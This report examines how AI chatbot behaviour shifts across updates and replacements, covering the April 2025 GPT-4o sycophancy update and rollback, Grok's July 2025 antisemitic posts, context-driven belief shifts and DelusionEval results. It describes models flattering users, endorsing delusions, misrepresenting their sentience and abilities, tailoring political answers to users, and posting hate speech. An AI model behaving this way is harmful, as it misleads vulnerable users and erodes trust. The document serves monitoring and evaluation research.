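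The departures from a straight line are more informative because they don't depend on the assumed directions. People born from 1950 to the mid-1950s were more excluded than those born just before or after. Zhang and Ma suggest that famine and the Cultural Revolution disrupted this group's childhood and schooling. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for the peak is mixed because, in one of the two surveys, the hierarchical model showed clearly higher exclusion only among people born from 1940 to 1944.

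### Age, period and cohort for AI models

For an AI model, the cohort is the release date, the period is the date of the test, and age is the time between them. A table of results for many models on many dates therefore has the same ambiguity as the GSS data. But testers can keep a model exactly as it was, which sociologists cannot do with people.

Suppose a researcher downloads a model's weights and runs them offline, always with the same prompts, software and settings. Individual answers may vary because the software picks words partly at random, but the probability of each answer stays the same. Age and period effects on the output are therefore zero, and any difference between two releases is a release effect, even if the researcher tests them years apart.

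Either zero is enough to determine all three slopes, so the other provides a check. Testing the same weights on two dates measures α + π, which should be zero apart from random variation. If it isn't, something in the test has changed. The guarantee covers only the output, not the score it receives. Graders can change their standards. This problem arises with votes on unchanged models in Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers.

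Researchers cannot assume that a hosted model, which runs on the provider's servers, has no age or period effects. A provider that tightens a safety classifier for all its models on the same day creates a period effect. Moving each model to cheaper settings six months after its release would create an age effect. Even Anthropic's promise of constant weights, described above, does not cover the software around the model. Repeated tests of one hosted model measure the sum of its age and period effects but cannot separate them.

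Separating updates from replacement does not require that division, because Kitagawa's formula counts any change in a model's behaviour while it is in service as an update, whatever the reason.

The distinction between age and period effects matters when a provider decides how to respond to worsening model behavior. Retiring models sooner would help if they behave worse the longer they are in service, but not if a change to a shared classifier caused the problem, because new models behind the same classifier would have the same fault.

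Even a cleanly measured release effect doesn't identify its cause, because the release date reflects both the company's training decisions and the text available for training. A 2026 model may answer a political question differently from its 2024 predecessor because the company trained it to. It may also answer differently without any deliberate change by the company, because the available text had come to include new laws, new politicians and different public opinion.

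If models from many companies shift in the same direction at about the same time, their training data are a likely cause, while a shift at only one company suggests that its own choices are responsible. This evidence is not conclusive, because companies also copy each other's methods. A company could settle the question by training two models on the same data with different methods, but outsiders can rarely run such an experiment on a leading model.

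### How a model could age if its weights never change

One possibility is outdated knowledge. A model trained in 2024 may keep naming the office-holders of 2024. Its answers stay the same, but more of them become wrong as the world changes, so its score on a test of current facts falls. The same can happen in a test of values, for example if a question concerns a law that a parliament has since repealed. Testers who keep the answers as well as the scores can see that the model's behaviour did not change.

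A model's outdated knowledge can also affect its behaviour in ordinary use. As time passes, people ask about more events after its training, so it may hedge or refuse more often. A fixed set of prompts would not detect this change, because the model would still answer every old question as before.

The other possibility is the text that accumulates in a model's context, which is everything the model processes before answering, such as the conversation so far, documents and saved memories. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how much this text can change a model's answers. They asked each model for its position, gave it a task that filled its context, then repeated the question. They use "beliefs" to mean a model's statements or actions, and don't claim that these match anything inside the model.

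In two of the tasks, one model tried to persuade another, either in a debate from opposite sides of a question or in a ten-round conversation. The questions came from 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that raised safety concerns, and the researchers ran each pair of models three times. In the other two tasks, a model worked alone, either reading up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures, half of them conservative and half progressive, or researching the same subjects on the web. The researchers compared its answers to 51 political survey questions before and after.

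They measured behaviour separately by giving the models practical tasks in which each action implied a position. The table shows the percentage of stated positions that changed, with the figure for behaviour in brackets. The persuasion column covers conversations in which the persuading model relied on factual information.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Web research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
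| GPT-5 | 54.7 (40.6) | 72.7 (43.3) | 13.5 (10.1) | 1.7 (9.9) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 (40.0) | 27.2 (37.8) | 18.4 (17.8) | 10.6 (14.9) |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 (23.9) | 37.8 (25.0) | 12.2 (9.1) | 10.1 (8.1) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 (17.8) | 24.4 (19.4) | 6.7 (15.6) | 5.3 (10.8) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 (25.6) | 9.5 (23.6) |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 (23.3) | 10.8 (24.7) |

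Some of these shifts are large. GPT-5's agreement with a statement moved by an average of 29 points on a 0-to-100 scale during a debate, which is more than a slight move across the midpoint. Stated positions tended to change in the early rounds of a conversation, while behaviour kept changing as the conversation went on. After a model read a text, its stated positions generally moved towards the text's politics.

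The general slant of a long text seems to be enough to cause these shifts, even without the passages most closely related to the topic. Geng and colleagues repeated part of the reading test after blanking out up to 200 of the sentences most closely related to each survey topic. With a selection of conservative texts, Grok 4 changed its position in 90% of cases when the texts were complete and in 83% to 90% of cases when those sentences were blanked out.

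The rates probably overstate what happens in ordinary use. The safety questions were chosen because one model accepted the request and another refused it, and positions on such requests may be easier to move. The figures are also raw differences between two answers, so they include some random variation, which matters most for small values such as GPT-5's 1.7% after web research. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may be more or less stable.

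It is also doubtful that these shifts last long enough to count as value change. Geng and colleagues asked the second question immediately after the task and did not measure how long the effect lasted. With fixed weights, the effect can last only as long as the text stays in the context. A new conversation starts without that text unless a memory feature carries it over.

This kind of ageing is therefore separate from the model's own age. A model released yesterday can already be deep into a long conversation. Because the release date and test date do not determine the length of the context, testers can vary it separately and measure its effect without the age-period-cohort problem. To compare models or dates, they should start every test in a new conversation with memory switched off. To find out what long-term users encounter, they can repeat the test after adding the same long text to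 each model's context.

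## Updates to a model in service: GPT-4o in April 2025 and Grok in July 2025

Outsiders who see a model's answers change can rarely establish the cause. Two changes in 2025 are exceptions because the companies identified the update responsible and removed it, which is also the only reason the changes were brief. In April, OpenAI retrained GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the update made it sycophantic. It flattered users and endorsed their ideas, doubts and anger whether or not these were justified. In July, Elon Musk's company xAI updated the software around its chatbot, Grok, changing the instructions the model received but not the model itself. Grok then posted antisemitic comments and praised Hitler.

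### How training made GPT-4o flatter its users

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in its first year, all under the same name.

Each update involved new post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. OpenAI first trains the base model on examples of ideal answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure whether an answer is accurate, helpful, safe, consistent with OpenAI's published rules for its models, and liked by users. When different answers score highest on different signals, the signals' relative weights determine which answer training reinforces.

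For the April update, OpenAI combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If the primary signal carries 90% of the weight, the frank answer scores 0.77 overall and the flattering one 0.63. If its share drops to 60%, the frank answer scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.72. The primary signal's own scores haven't changed, but once its weight falls below two thirds, training pushes the model towards flattery.

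OpenAI gave no figures for the real weights, and its statements differ on how new the thumbs signal was. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter OpenAI statement from a few days earlier, describes thumbs feedback as already part of training and attributes the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback. The evidence that the update caused the flattery is therefore stronger than the evidence about which part of it was responsible.

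### Why OpenAI released it

Before releasing an update, OpenAI ran fixed tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, safety tests, and hands-on sessions with expert staff. It also ran A/B tests, in which it gave a small number of users the new version and compared their reactions with those of other users. The results of the fixed tests of the April version generally looked good, and users in the A/B tests seemed to like it. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems.

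The A/B tests were a poor substitute because they relied on thumbs ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. OpenAI had just trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings, so good ratings were to be expected and were weak evidence that the new version served users better.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that the winning candidate, which staff called HH, did best in the A/B tests because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user. Three employees said the team set up an internal chat channel to discuss sycophancy.

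In OpenAI's own, milder account, some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. On either account, the company had a warning before release but gave more weight to the A/B tests, a decision it later called wrong.

### What the rollback establishes

OpenAI released the update to GPT-4o over two days, Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025. It told users in its release notes that the model would be more proactive and better at guiding conversations. Users soon complained about flattery, and by Sunday the company agreed that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

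A rollback is strong evidence of cause because any rival explanation has to account for both the change and its reversal. Flattery might have risen because new users arrived or because people began asking for more personal advice, but either trend is very unlikely to have started with the update and stopped when OpenAI withdrew it. Replacement is also unlikely, because the model's name stayed the same, the public was much the same, and usage shares can't have moved far in five days.

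The rollback also helps separate the effect of the version from the effect of the date, because users had the old version, then the new one, then the old one again. If something about late April had caused the flattery, the old version should have shown it too when it returned. Doctors sometimes use the same logic with a single patient, withdrawing a treatment to see whether the symptoms come back.

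The most serious weakness in the inference for GPT-4o, however, is that OpenAI had no regular test for sycophancy, so it could not compare rates of flattery before, during and after the update. The evidence is mostly complaints and impressions, which depend on publicity. Once people had shared absurd examples, others went looking for more, and the announcement of a fix gave them a reason to stop. Running the same prompts on both versions would have avoided this problem.

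OpenAI also changed the system prompt a day before the rollback, which may account for some of the improvement. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, published a comparison of the two prompts. It showed that OpenAI had replaced an instruction to match the user's "vibe" with one to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". An OpenAI employee initially blamed the original prompt, and Willison presented the line about the user's vibe as the cause. OpenAI later said that it wasn't, and other observers reported that the line had been there for much longer. If so, the line can't by itself explain the sudden change in GPT-4o's behavior.

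The version OpenAI restored was itself sycophantic. According to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, blamed "the last couple of" updates, not just the latest. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known as GG, because it did not want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The rollback is good evidence that the April update added flattery, but not that the earlier level was acceptable. Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, raised this question soon afterwards in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*. OpenAI did not retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT until February 2026.

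### Grok and the instructions outside the model

People on X, Musk's social network, can ask Grok a question by tagging @grok in a post. xAI traced Grok's antisemitic posts of 8 July 2025 to an update to code "upstream" of this function, meaning code that prepares the model's input. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company said the update went live at about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July and added a set of outdated instructions.

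The web page *Groks instructies* reproduces xAI's statement, in which the company asserts that the cause was independent of the language model. The page also reports that xAI switched @grok off at about 3:13 PM on 8 July, 16 hours and 13 minutes after the update, which matches the 16 hours xAI reported.

xAI used ablation (removing parts of a system and checking whether the behaviour persists) to find the lines responsible. It blamed three instructions. The first described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", the second was to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third was to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. xAI said that in a thread that already contained hate speech, these lines led Grok to reinforce it instead of refusing or answering responsibly.

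Ablation can be more precise than a rollback because it can identify which part of an update changed the model's behavior. xAI also said that other services using Grok models were unaffected. If the same model behaved normally there without the added instructions, the fault probably lay outside the weights. After deleting the instructions, xAI replayed the posts and threads that had produced the offensive answers and said that this confirmed the fix. But it gave no figures for any of these tests, so outsiders have to rely on its account of the results.

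Grok's return to normal is weaker evidence than GPT-4o's. xAI rebuilt the whole system around @grok instead of just restoring its earlier state. Czopek (2025) adds in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that Grok 4 replaced Grok 3 on 9 July, a change planned before the incident. Any later improvement on X could have come from deleting the instructions, rebuilding the software or replacing the model.

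### Did the trouble start earlier?

The 16-hour update can't explain everything that Grok posted that week. According to The Algemeiner's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Promoted Antisemitic Conspiracy Trope After New Upgrade*, Gizmodo reported on 6 July that Grok was repeating a conspiracy theory about Jewish control of Hollywood. eWeek notes that in June Grok had called claims of "Jewish control" antisemitic. Its answers on this subject therefore began to change at least a day before the code update.

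Other updates are plausible causes. Musk announced on Friday 4 July that xAI had improved Grok "significantly", and the company then edited Grok's main system prompt. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* that the new prompt told Grok to assume that media opinions were biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" views it could substantiate. His source dated this edit to Monday 7 July, while Czopek places it over the holiday weekend. eWeek reports several edits between Sunday and Tuesday, so both dates may be right.

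The Decoder reports in *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* that the New York Times tested Grok repeatedly and found that by 11 July xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions. The Decoder attributes most of these changes to simple edits to the prompt.

The historian Angus Johnston also rejected the idea that users had simply manipulated Grok into offensive posts. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts* quotes him calling xAI's explanations "easily falsified". Engadget reports that some replies contained Nazi references that nobody had asked for.

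It seems most likely that the outdated instructions made Grok's behaviour much worse on 8 July, and that earlier updates had already moved it in the same direction. xAI's ablations could support the claim about the instructions without ruling out a contribution from the main prompt, since both were present at the time. To measure each contribution, xAI would have needed to test the model with both, with each alone, and with neither.

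### The promises xAI made in May

Grok had a similar failure two months earlier, after someone altered its system prompt without authorisation in the early hours of 14 May 2025. It began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects such as baseball. Users noticed, and heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that the problem was over within a few hours. xAI restored the previous prompt, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). The evidence that the prompt caused the behaviour is therefore clearer than in July, when the company rebuilt the system.

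xAI said that the person had bypassed its review of prompt changes. In the statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, it promised to publish its prompts, prevent edits without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

These measures did not prevent the July incident. The outdated instructions reached Grok through other code, and Willison found that the line about political correctness did not appear in the published prompt history, so anyone relying on that history would have missed the change. Monitoring was also slow. xAI said it noticed the offensive answers on the morning of 8 July, but it left @grok running until 3:13 PM, at least three hours later. In its first public statement, reported in Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025), the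 company thanked X users for helping it identify the problem quickly.

### An update that monitoring caught

About five weeks after the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI withdrew a new snapshot of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, because of the rise in content flags mentioned above. OpenAI had intended the snapshot to improve the length of the model's answers.

OpenAI did not say what the flags covered, how much they rose or whether they fell again afterwards, so there is little public evidence of the cause. If the new snapshot wrote longer answers, flags might have become more common because there was more text to flag. This case is still a better example of detection than the other two, because OpenAI was already counting flags before the update. It could compare the new snapshot with a baseline and did not have to wait for complaints.

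| | GPT-4o, April 2025 | o4-mini, June 2025 | Grok, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | The model, through new post-training | The snapshot in service | Instructions added by code outside the model |
| Who noticed | Some testers before release, many users after it | Automated monitoring | Users and xAI staff |
| Time in service | About five days | Less than a week | About 16 hours |
| Check that could have caught it | A sycophancy test before release | The existing count of content flags | Test threads sent through @grok after each code change |

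Automated monitoring was not necessarily faster than complaints. xAI acted within a day because Grok's posts were public and plainly offensive. Complaints are less reliable for detecting a change like flattery, which many people enjoy, and would be of little use for detecting a change too small for any single user to notice.

Some releases now include tests for sycophancy. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) describes one in which Anthropic scored its models from 1 to 10 in about 4,000 automated investigations each, with lower scores meaning less sycophancy. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 and its predecessor, Opus 5, averaged 1.77. OpenAI could have compared HH with GG in the same way. It would also have needed to test an older version of GPT-4o, because comparing each update only with the one before can miss a series of small increases.

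Testing only new releases would not be enough. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) measured sycophancy in 102 models from 17 companies and found no trend towards more sycophancy in later releases. This is useful evidence about replacement, but such a comparison can easily miss a version that was in service for only five days.

For Grok, a test of the model alone would have found nothing, because the fault was in the code around it. xAI needed to test the whole system through @grok, including its replies to hostile threads. A simpler check would have compared the full instructions reaching the model with an approved copy and flagged any difference. That would have exposed the July change at the first request, without anyone having to judge Grok's answers. It would not have helped with GPT-4o, where the change was in the weights.

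Outsiders can also run regular checks. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), researchers put the same political questions to chatbots twice a day and found several changes in models whose names stayed the same. On some days, Claude Sonnet 5 gave its knowledge cutoff as August 2026 instead of January, and its other answers changed on exactly those days. As with a rollback, the repeated switching makes coincidence unlikely, but it does not show what Anthropic had changed.

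The timing of such checks matters when a change is brief. Grok's July update lasted 16 hours, so one test a day at a random hour would have had about a two-in-three chance of falling within it. With two tests a day, twelve hours apart, at least one would certainly have fallen within it.

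## A model replaced: from GPT-4o to GPT-5 and its successors

OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic April 2025 update within days, but replacing GPT-4o altogether took about six months. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it made the new model the default for all logged-in ChatGPT users and removed GPT-4o. Users protested, and *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Sam Altman promised a few days later to keep GPT-4o for paying users. Altman also said OpenAI would watch how many people used it before deciding when to retire it.

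OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced the retirement two weeks earlier, saying that most use had moved to GPT-5.2 and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It also said that feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o's warmth had shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

After the retirement, business and education customers could still use GPT-4o inside custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular task) until 3 April, and the model remained available through the API, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Researchers could therefore keep testing it, and some of its admirers used the API to set up their own versions.

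Quiroz-Gutrierez converts the 0.1% figure to about 100,000 people by assuming 100 million daily users. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* reported more than 700 million weekly users in September 2025, so the true number may have been higher. Free users could not select GPT-4o, so its share among people who had the choice was higher than 0.1%. If one user in twenty paid, for instance, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers.

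### Choosing a new model or being moved to one

Some users replace a model themselves by selecting another in ChatGPT's menu. OpenAI replaces it for others by changing the default, retiring the old model, or switching them to a smaller one when they reach a usage limit.

Most replacement in ChatGPT is probably of the second kind. Free users had no alternative to GPT-5 in August 2025. On 5 May 2026, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.3 Instant with GPT-5.5 Instant as the default for everyone, and only paying users could keep using the old model for another three months. Even users who can choose a model may not do so. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* says that users largely ignored the menu for switching models.

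Retirement can also change the model in the middle of a conversation. After OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 in March 2026, existing conversations continued on GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4 Thinking or GPT-5.4 Pro, depending on which version of GPT-5.1 the person had been using. On 12 June, OpenAI retired GPT-5.2 and moved its conversations to GPT-5.5. At the time, OpenAI said that models would generally stay in ChatGPT for 90 days after the release of a successor.

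Users may not get every answer from the model they select. In September 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, announced a test of "safety routing" in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). When a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics, ChatGPT could switch to a reasoning model or to GPT-5 for individual messages. Someone who had chosen GPT-4o for emotional support might have received some of the most sensitive answers from another model. Counts of how many people select a model can therefore overstate how much that model is used.

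Whether users choose a new model or are moved to it also affects how well researchers can measure the effect of a replacement. People who stayed with GPT-4o until 2026 did so because they liked it, and their conversations probably differed from other users'. Comparing those conversations with GPT-5.2 users' would therefore mix differences between the models with differences between their users. When OpenAI moves everyone on a known date, researchers can compare the same people's conversations just before and after the switch, and a sudden change in the answers is easier to attribute to the model.

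Forcing a small share of users onto a new model can matter a lot to them and still barely change the average. If 0.1% of use moved to a model that showed some behaviour 35 percentage points less often, the overall rate would fall by 0.035 points. Most of the effect on the average from replacing GPT-4o must have come earlier, when free users lost it and as subscribers moved away over the following months.

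### Delusion-related behaviour along the GPT line

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested how chatbots respond to people who are losing touch with reality. They obtained transcripts from 18 people who reported delusions and psychological harm linked to their use of chatbots. They selected 589 excerpts from these transcripts, most about 20 messages long, that each contained at least one of 16 behaviours of interest. GPT-4o had written most of the chatbot messages.

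The researchers replayed these conversations to newer and older models. At each user message, the tested model received the original transcript up to that point and wrote one reply. That reply was not added to the transcript, so it could not influence later replies. Another model, GPT-5.1, then scored each reply from 0 to 10 for the behaviour being studied, and the researchers counted the behaviour as present if the score was above a set cutoff. In earlier checks, this kind of scoring matched human judgement about 78% of the time.

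Four of the behaviours make up the "delusional" category. The table shows the percentage of replies in which four OpenAI models produced each of these behaviours and two from other categories. The dates identify the snapshots.

| Behaviour | GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | GPT-4o (November 2024) | GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delusional category overall | 32.3 | 50.3 | about 50 | 15.6 |
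| – endorses a delusion | 18.5 | 36.7 | 32.1 | 1.2 |
| – misrepresents its sentience | 18.1 | 45.4 | 40.8 | 13.9 |
| – misrepresents its abilities | 26.6 | 36.9 | 39.7 | 5.1 |
| – takes up metaphysical themes | 65.0 | 80.6 | 80.8 | 41.1 |
| Discourages self-harm | 16.6 | 30.0 | 20.3 | 70.0 |
| Gives a reflective summary | 13.1 | 21.7 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Replacing a model can therefore move behaviour in either direction. Delusional replies became more common between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, then much less common by GPT-5.4. With only 18 participants, the size of each change is uncertain, but its direction is fairly secure. The 95% interval is 14.6 to 22.2 points for the rise and 27.7 to 41.6 points for the later fall. Both directions also held when the researchers left out any one participant.

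The category average hides large differences. GPT-5.4 almost never endorsed a delusion, but it still took up metaphysical themes in 41% of replies. Reflective summaries, which the researchers class as sycophantic, became more common with every model in the table. Overall sycophancy fell from 35.5% in GPT-4o to about 21% in GPT-5.4, which only returned it to roughly the level of GPT-4 Turbo two years earlier.

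Adding 350 earlier messages to the context also raised the share of GPT-5.4's replies that failed to discourage self-harm, from 30.0% to 41.1%. A replacement that looks safe in short tests may therefore be less safe for the people who talk to it most.

### What the comparison can and cannot attribute to replacement

The original transcripts are a poor baseline for these results. In them, 86.2% of the replies were delusional, but when Moore and colleagues reran GPT-4o on the same conversations, the rate was 50.3%. About half of the roughly 71-point drop from the original transcripts to GPT-5.4 therefore appears without any new model. The researchers had selected conversations because the behaviour occurred in them, so it was likely to be less frequent in a rerun. ChatGPT's system prompt, its memory of earlier conversations and a different snapshot of GPT-4o may also have contributed to the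 difference.

Even the comparison between rerun models may exaggerate GPT-4o's faults, because the selection favours situations where GPT-4o behaved badly and leaves out any where only GPT-4 Turbo would have. This is unlikely to explain everything, since some models from other companies did worse than GPT-4o on the same conversations. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 64.1% for delusional replies.

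Moore and colleagues list the use of another model's messages as a limitation, since a newer model might never have let a conversation reach that point. But the test is fairly realistic for users whose conversations OpenAI moved to a successor, because the new model inherited conversations that an older one had shaped.

The results also can't show when the fall occurred, because Moore and colleagues tested no model from GPT-5 to GPT-5.3. A Princeton comparison of GPT-4o and GPT-5, described below, covers part of that gap. In March 2026, most people got GPT-5.3 Instant by default, not GPT-5.4.

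Some of the improvement may have come from updates. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that the October 2025 update to GPT-5, which kept its name, cut unsatisfactory answers in conversations about mental distress by 65% to 80%. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that, in tests before and after the update, the share of answers that followed OpenAI's rules rose from 27% to 92% on psychosis-related prompts and from 77% to 91% on suicide-related ones. These figures imply that unsatisfactory answers fell by 89% and 61%, so the range of 65% to 80% probably comes from a different measurement.

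OpenAI also compared the updated GPT-5 with GPT-4o on conversations about suicide and self-harm. heise online's *ChatGPT* says it is unclear why the company used a different model for that comparison. Comparing GPT-5 before and after the October update measures the effect of the update alone, while comparing the updated version with GPT-4o also includes the effect of the earlier replacement.

### Sorting OpenAI's release notes

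OpenAI's public notes give some idea of how often each kind of change happens. From January to May 2026, OpenAI published 13 entries in its *Model Release Notes*, which fall into these groups:

| Type of change | Entries | Dates in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch or retirement of a model | 7 | 29 January; 5 and 13 February; 5, 11 and 18 March; 28 May |
| Update under an unchanged name | 3 | 10 February; 16 March; 28 May |
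| Change to the system prompt | 1 | 22 January |
| Change in thinking time | 1 | 4 February |
| Unclear | 1 | 3 March |

The entries do not match events one to one. The 29 January entry announces a retirement that the 13 February entry confirms, and the entry on thinking time covers changes on three dates.

None of the three same-name updates can be confirmed as a change to the weights. OpenAI describes their effects, such as a more measured tone in February and fewer teasing phrases like "You'll never believe…" in March. Either retraining or a new prompt could have produced these effects. OpenAI identifies the system prompt as what changed only in the January entry, which makes retraining more likely for the others but does not establish it.

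The *Model Release Notes* are also incomplete. The separate *ChatGPT release notes* list two more launches in the same months: GPT-5.3 Instant Mini on 9 April and GPT-5.5 Instant on 5 May. A machine-translated Urdu version, OpenAI's *ChatGPT — ریلیز نوٹس*, also lists the launch of GPT-5.5 on 23 April, which the English version omits. Counting these three launches, launches and retirements account for 10 of 16 entries. The *ChatGPT release notes* also record that on 17 March OpenAI withdrew the "Nerdy" personality setting and moved its users to the default.

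The gaps make updates easier to miss than replacements. On 24 June, OpenAI changed how GPT-5.5 Instant, which it called its most-used model in ChatGPT, responds to people seeking advice or making decisions. It announced the change only in the *ChatGPT release notes*. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which copies OpenAI's model notes, lists a 29 October update to GPT-6 that is missing from the *ChatGPT release notes*. A researcher looking for the cause of a sudden change should therefore check both.

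From June to October, the two sets of notes together contain 13 more entries about text models in ordinary chat. Seven announce launches or retirements, three announce same-name updates, and two concern thinking settings or automatic switching between models. The remaining entry, from 6 August, combines an update with a replacement. Replacements are the most common type in both periods, but these counts are weak evidence of which type changed behaviour more, because one update can affect hundreds of millions of people while the retirement of a little-used model may affect very few.

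### Changes that fit more than one category

The unclear entry of 3 March is titled "GPT-5.3 Instant Update", but it describes a model with a new version number, which took over from GPT-5.2 Instant as the fast model for everyday questions. OpenAI described the next such change on the same day as both an update and a replacement, and both descriptions are accurate. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) announced that the company was "updating ChatGPT's default model", while the company's release notes said that GPT-5.5 Instant "replaces GPT-5.3 Instant".

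To developers, the same launch could look like an update, because the API offered GPT-5.5 Instant under the alias chat-latest, according to Neowin's *OpenAI upgrades ChatGPT's default Instant model with better accuracy and personalization*.

On 6 August, OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced an update to GPT-5.6 Sol for Plus and Pro subscribers and a new default model, GPT-5.6 Luna, for free users. Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests on financial, medical and legal prompts, answers with at least one factual error were 68% less common with Sol and 62% less common with Luna than with GPT-5.5 Instant. The Luna figure measures the replacement free users experienced, but measuring the update for subscribers who already used Sol would require a comparison with the earlier Sol.

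OpenAI updated Sol only in ordinary chat and left its Work and Codex services unchanged. From then on, "GPT-5.6 Sol" referred to two versions in service at the same time.

The October update to GPT-6 created a similar difference in a behaviour that counts as a value. OpenAI made the model's answers more concise and less flattering for signed-out users and those on the free and cheaper Go plans. Plus and Pro subscribers received the change only in the fallback model used after they reached their limit. A tester with a Plus account could therefore have measured GPT-6's flattery every day that month and found no change.

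### Which unit suits which question

The same change in ChatGPT can count as an update or a replacement, as it can when an alias moves to a new snapshot. If everyone had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, Kitagawa's formula would attribute the whole 34.7-point fall in delusional replies to updates if the unit is the product, or to replacement if the unit is the snapshot.

Comparing models by name usually mixes the effects of replacement and updates. Moore and colleagues tested a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, six months after the name first appeared. Its difference from GPT-4 Turbo therefore combines the effect of switching models with that of any updates OpenAI made to GPT-4o in those six months.

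The product is the best unit of analysis for what users experience. Most people use whatever model ChatGPT offers, and a jump in flattery affects them equally whether or not the version number has changed. But since August 2026, an average for the whole product has combined people on quite different models, so it needs to be broken down by plan. It can also hide small groups, such as the people who still used GPT-4o in February.

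A claim about an evaluation should refer to the snapshot tested, because the result applies only to that version. OpenAI's system card, *GPT-5.5 Instant*, uses GPT-5.3 Instant as the main baseline and explains that no GPT-5.4 Instant exists. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant on 28 May and again on 24 June, so results for the launch version may not describe what people used in July. The October 2025 addendum shows that OpenAI can publish a separate evaluation for an update.

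None of these units shows who decided on a change. OpenAI decides when to update a model, change the default or retire an old model, and the formula counts the last two decisions as replacement if names or snapshots are the unit. To assign responsibility, an analyst needs to separate switches users made while the old model was still available from switches OpenAI made for them. Subscribers who left GPT-4o between August 2025 and February 2026 mostly chose to, but free users had no choice when they lost it in August. OpenAI was as responsible for the resulting change in free users' answers as it was for the April update.

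## Political and moral positions across successive releases

Successive models can also differ in the opinions they state when asked. These opinions are harder to compare than delusional replies because a chatbot may refuse to give one, and its answer may depend on who is asking.

### Grok 3 and Grok 4.3 on abortion

Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, tested six companies' systems with 7,500 scripted conversations. In most of them, a simulated user revealed a political identity over seven messages of small talk, asked a question such as "So should abortion be legal?", and then pressed twice for a direct answer. The abortion scripts used five identities, ranging from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. The scripts were otherwise the same, so systematic differences in the answers came from what the user had revealed.

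Two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, classified each answer as a position or a refusal. An answer that set out both sides without endorsing either counted as a refusal. The models then scored each position from 0 (abortion should be illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). They agreed in 93.9% of cases, and their scores correlated at 0.74 with a human coder's scores on a sample.

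Timoneda measures accommodation as the number of points the answer moves towards the user's side for each step in the user's political identity. A system that gives every user the same answer scores zero. GPT-5.5 scored 0.79 on abortion, where its position averaged 8.40 for strongly liberal users and 4.82 for strongly conservative ones.

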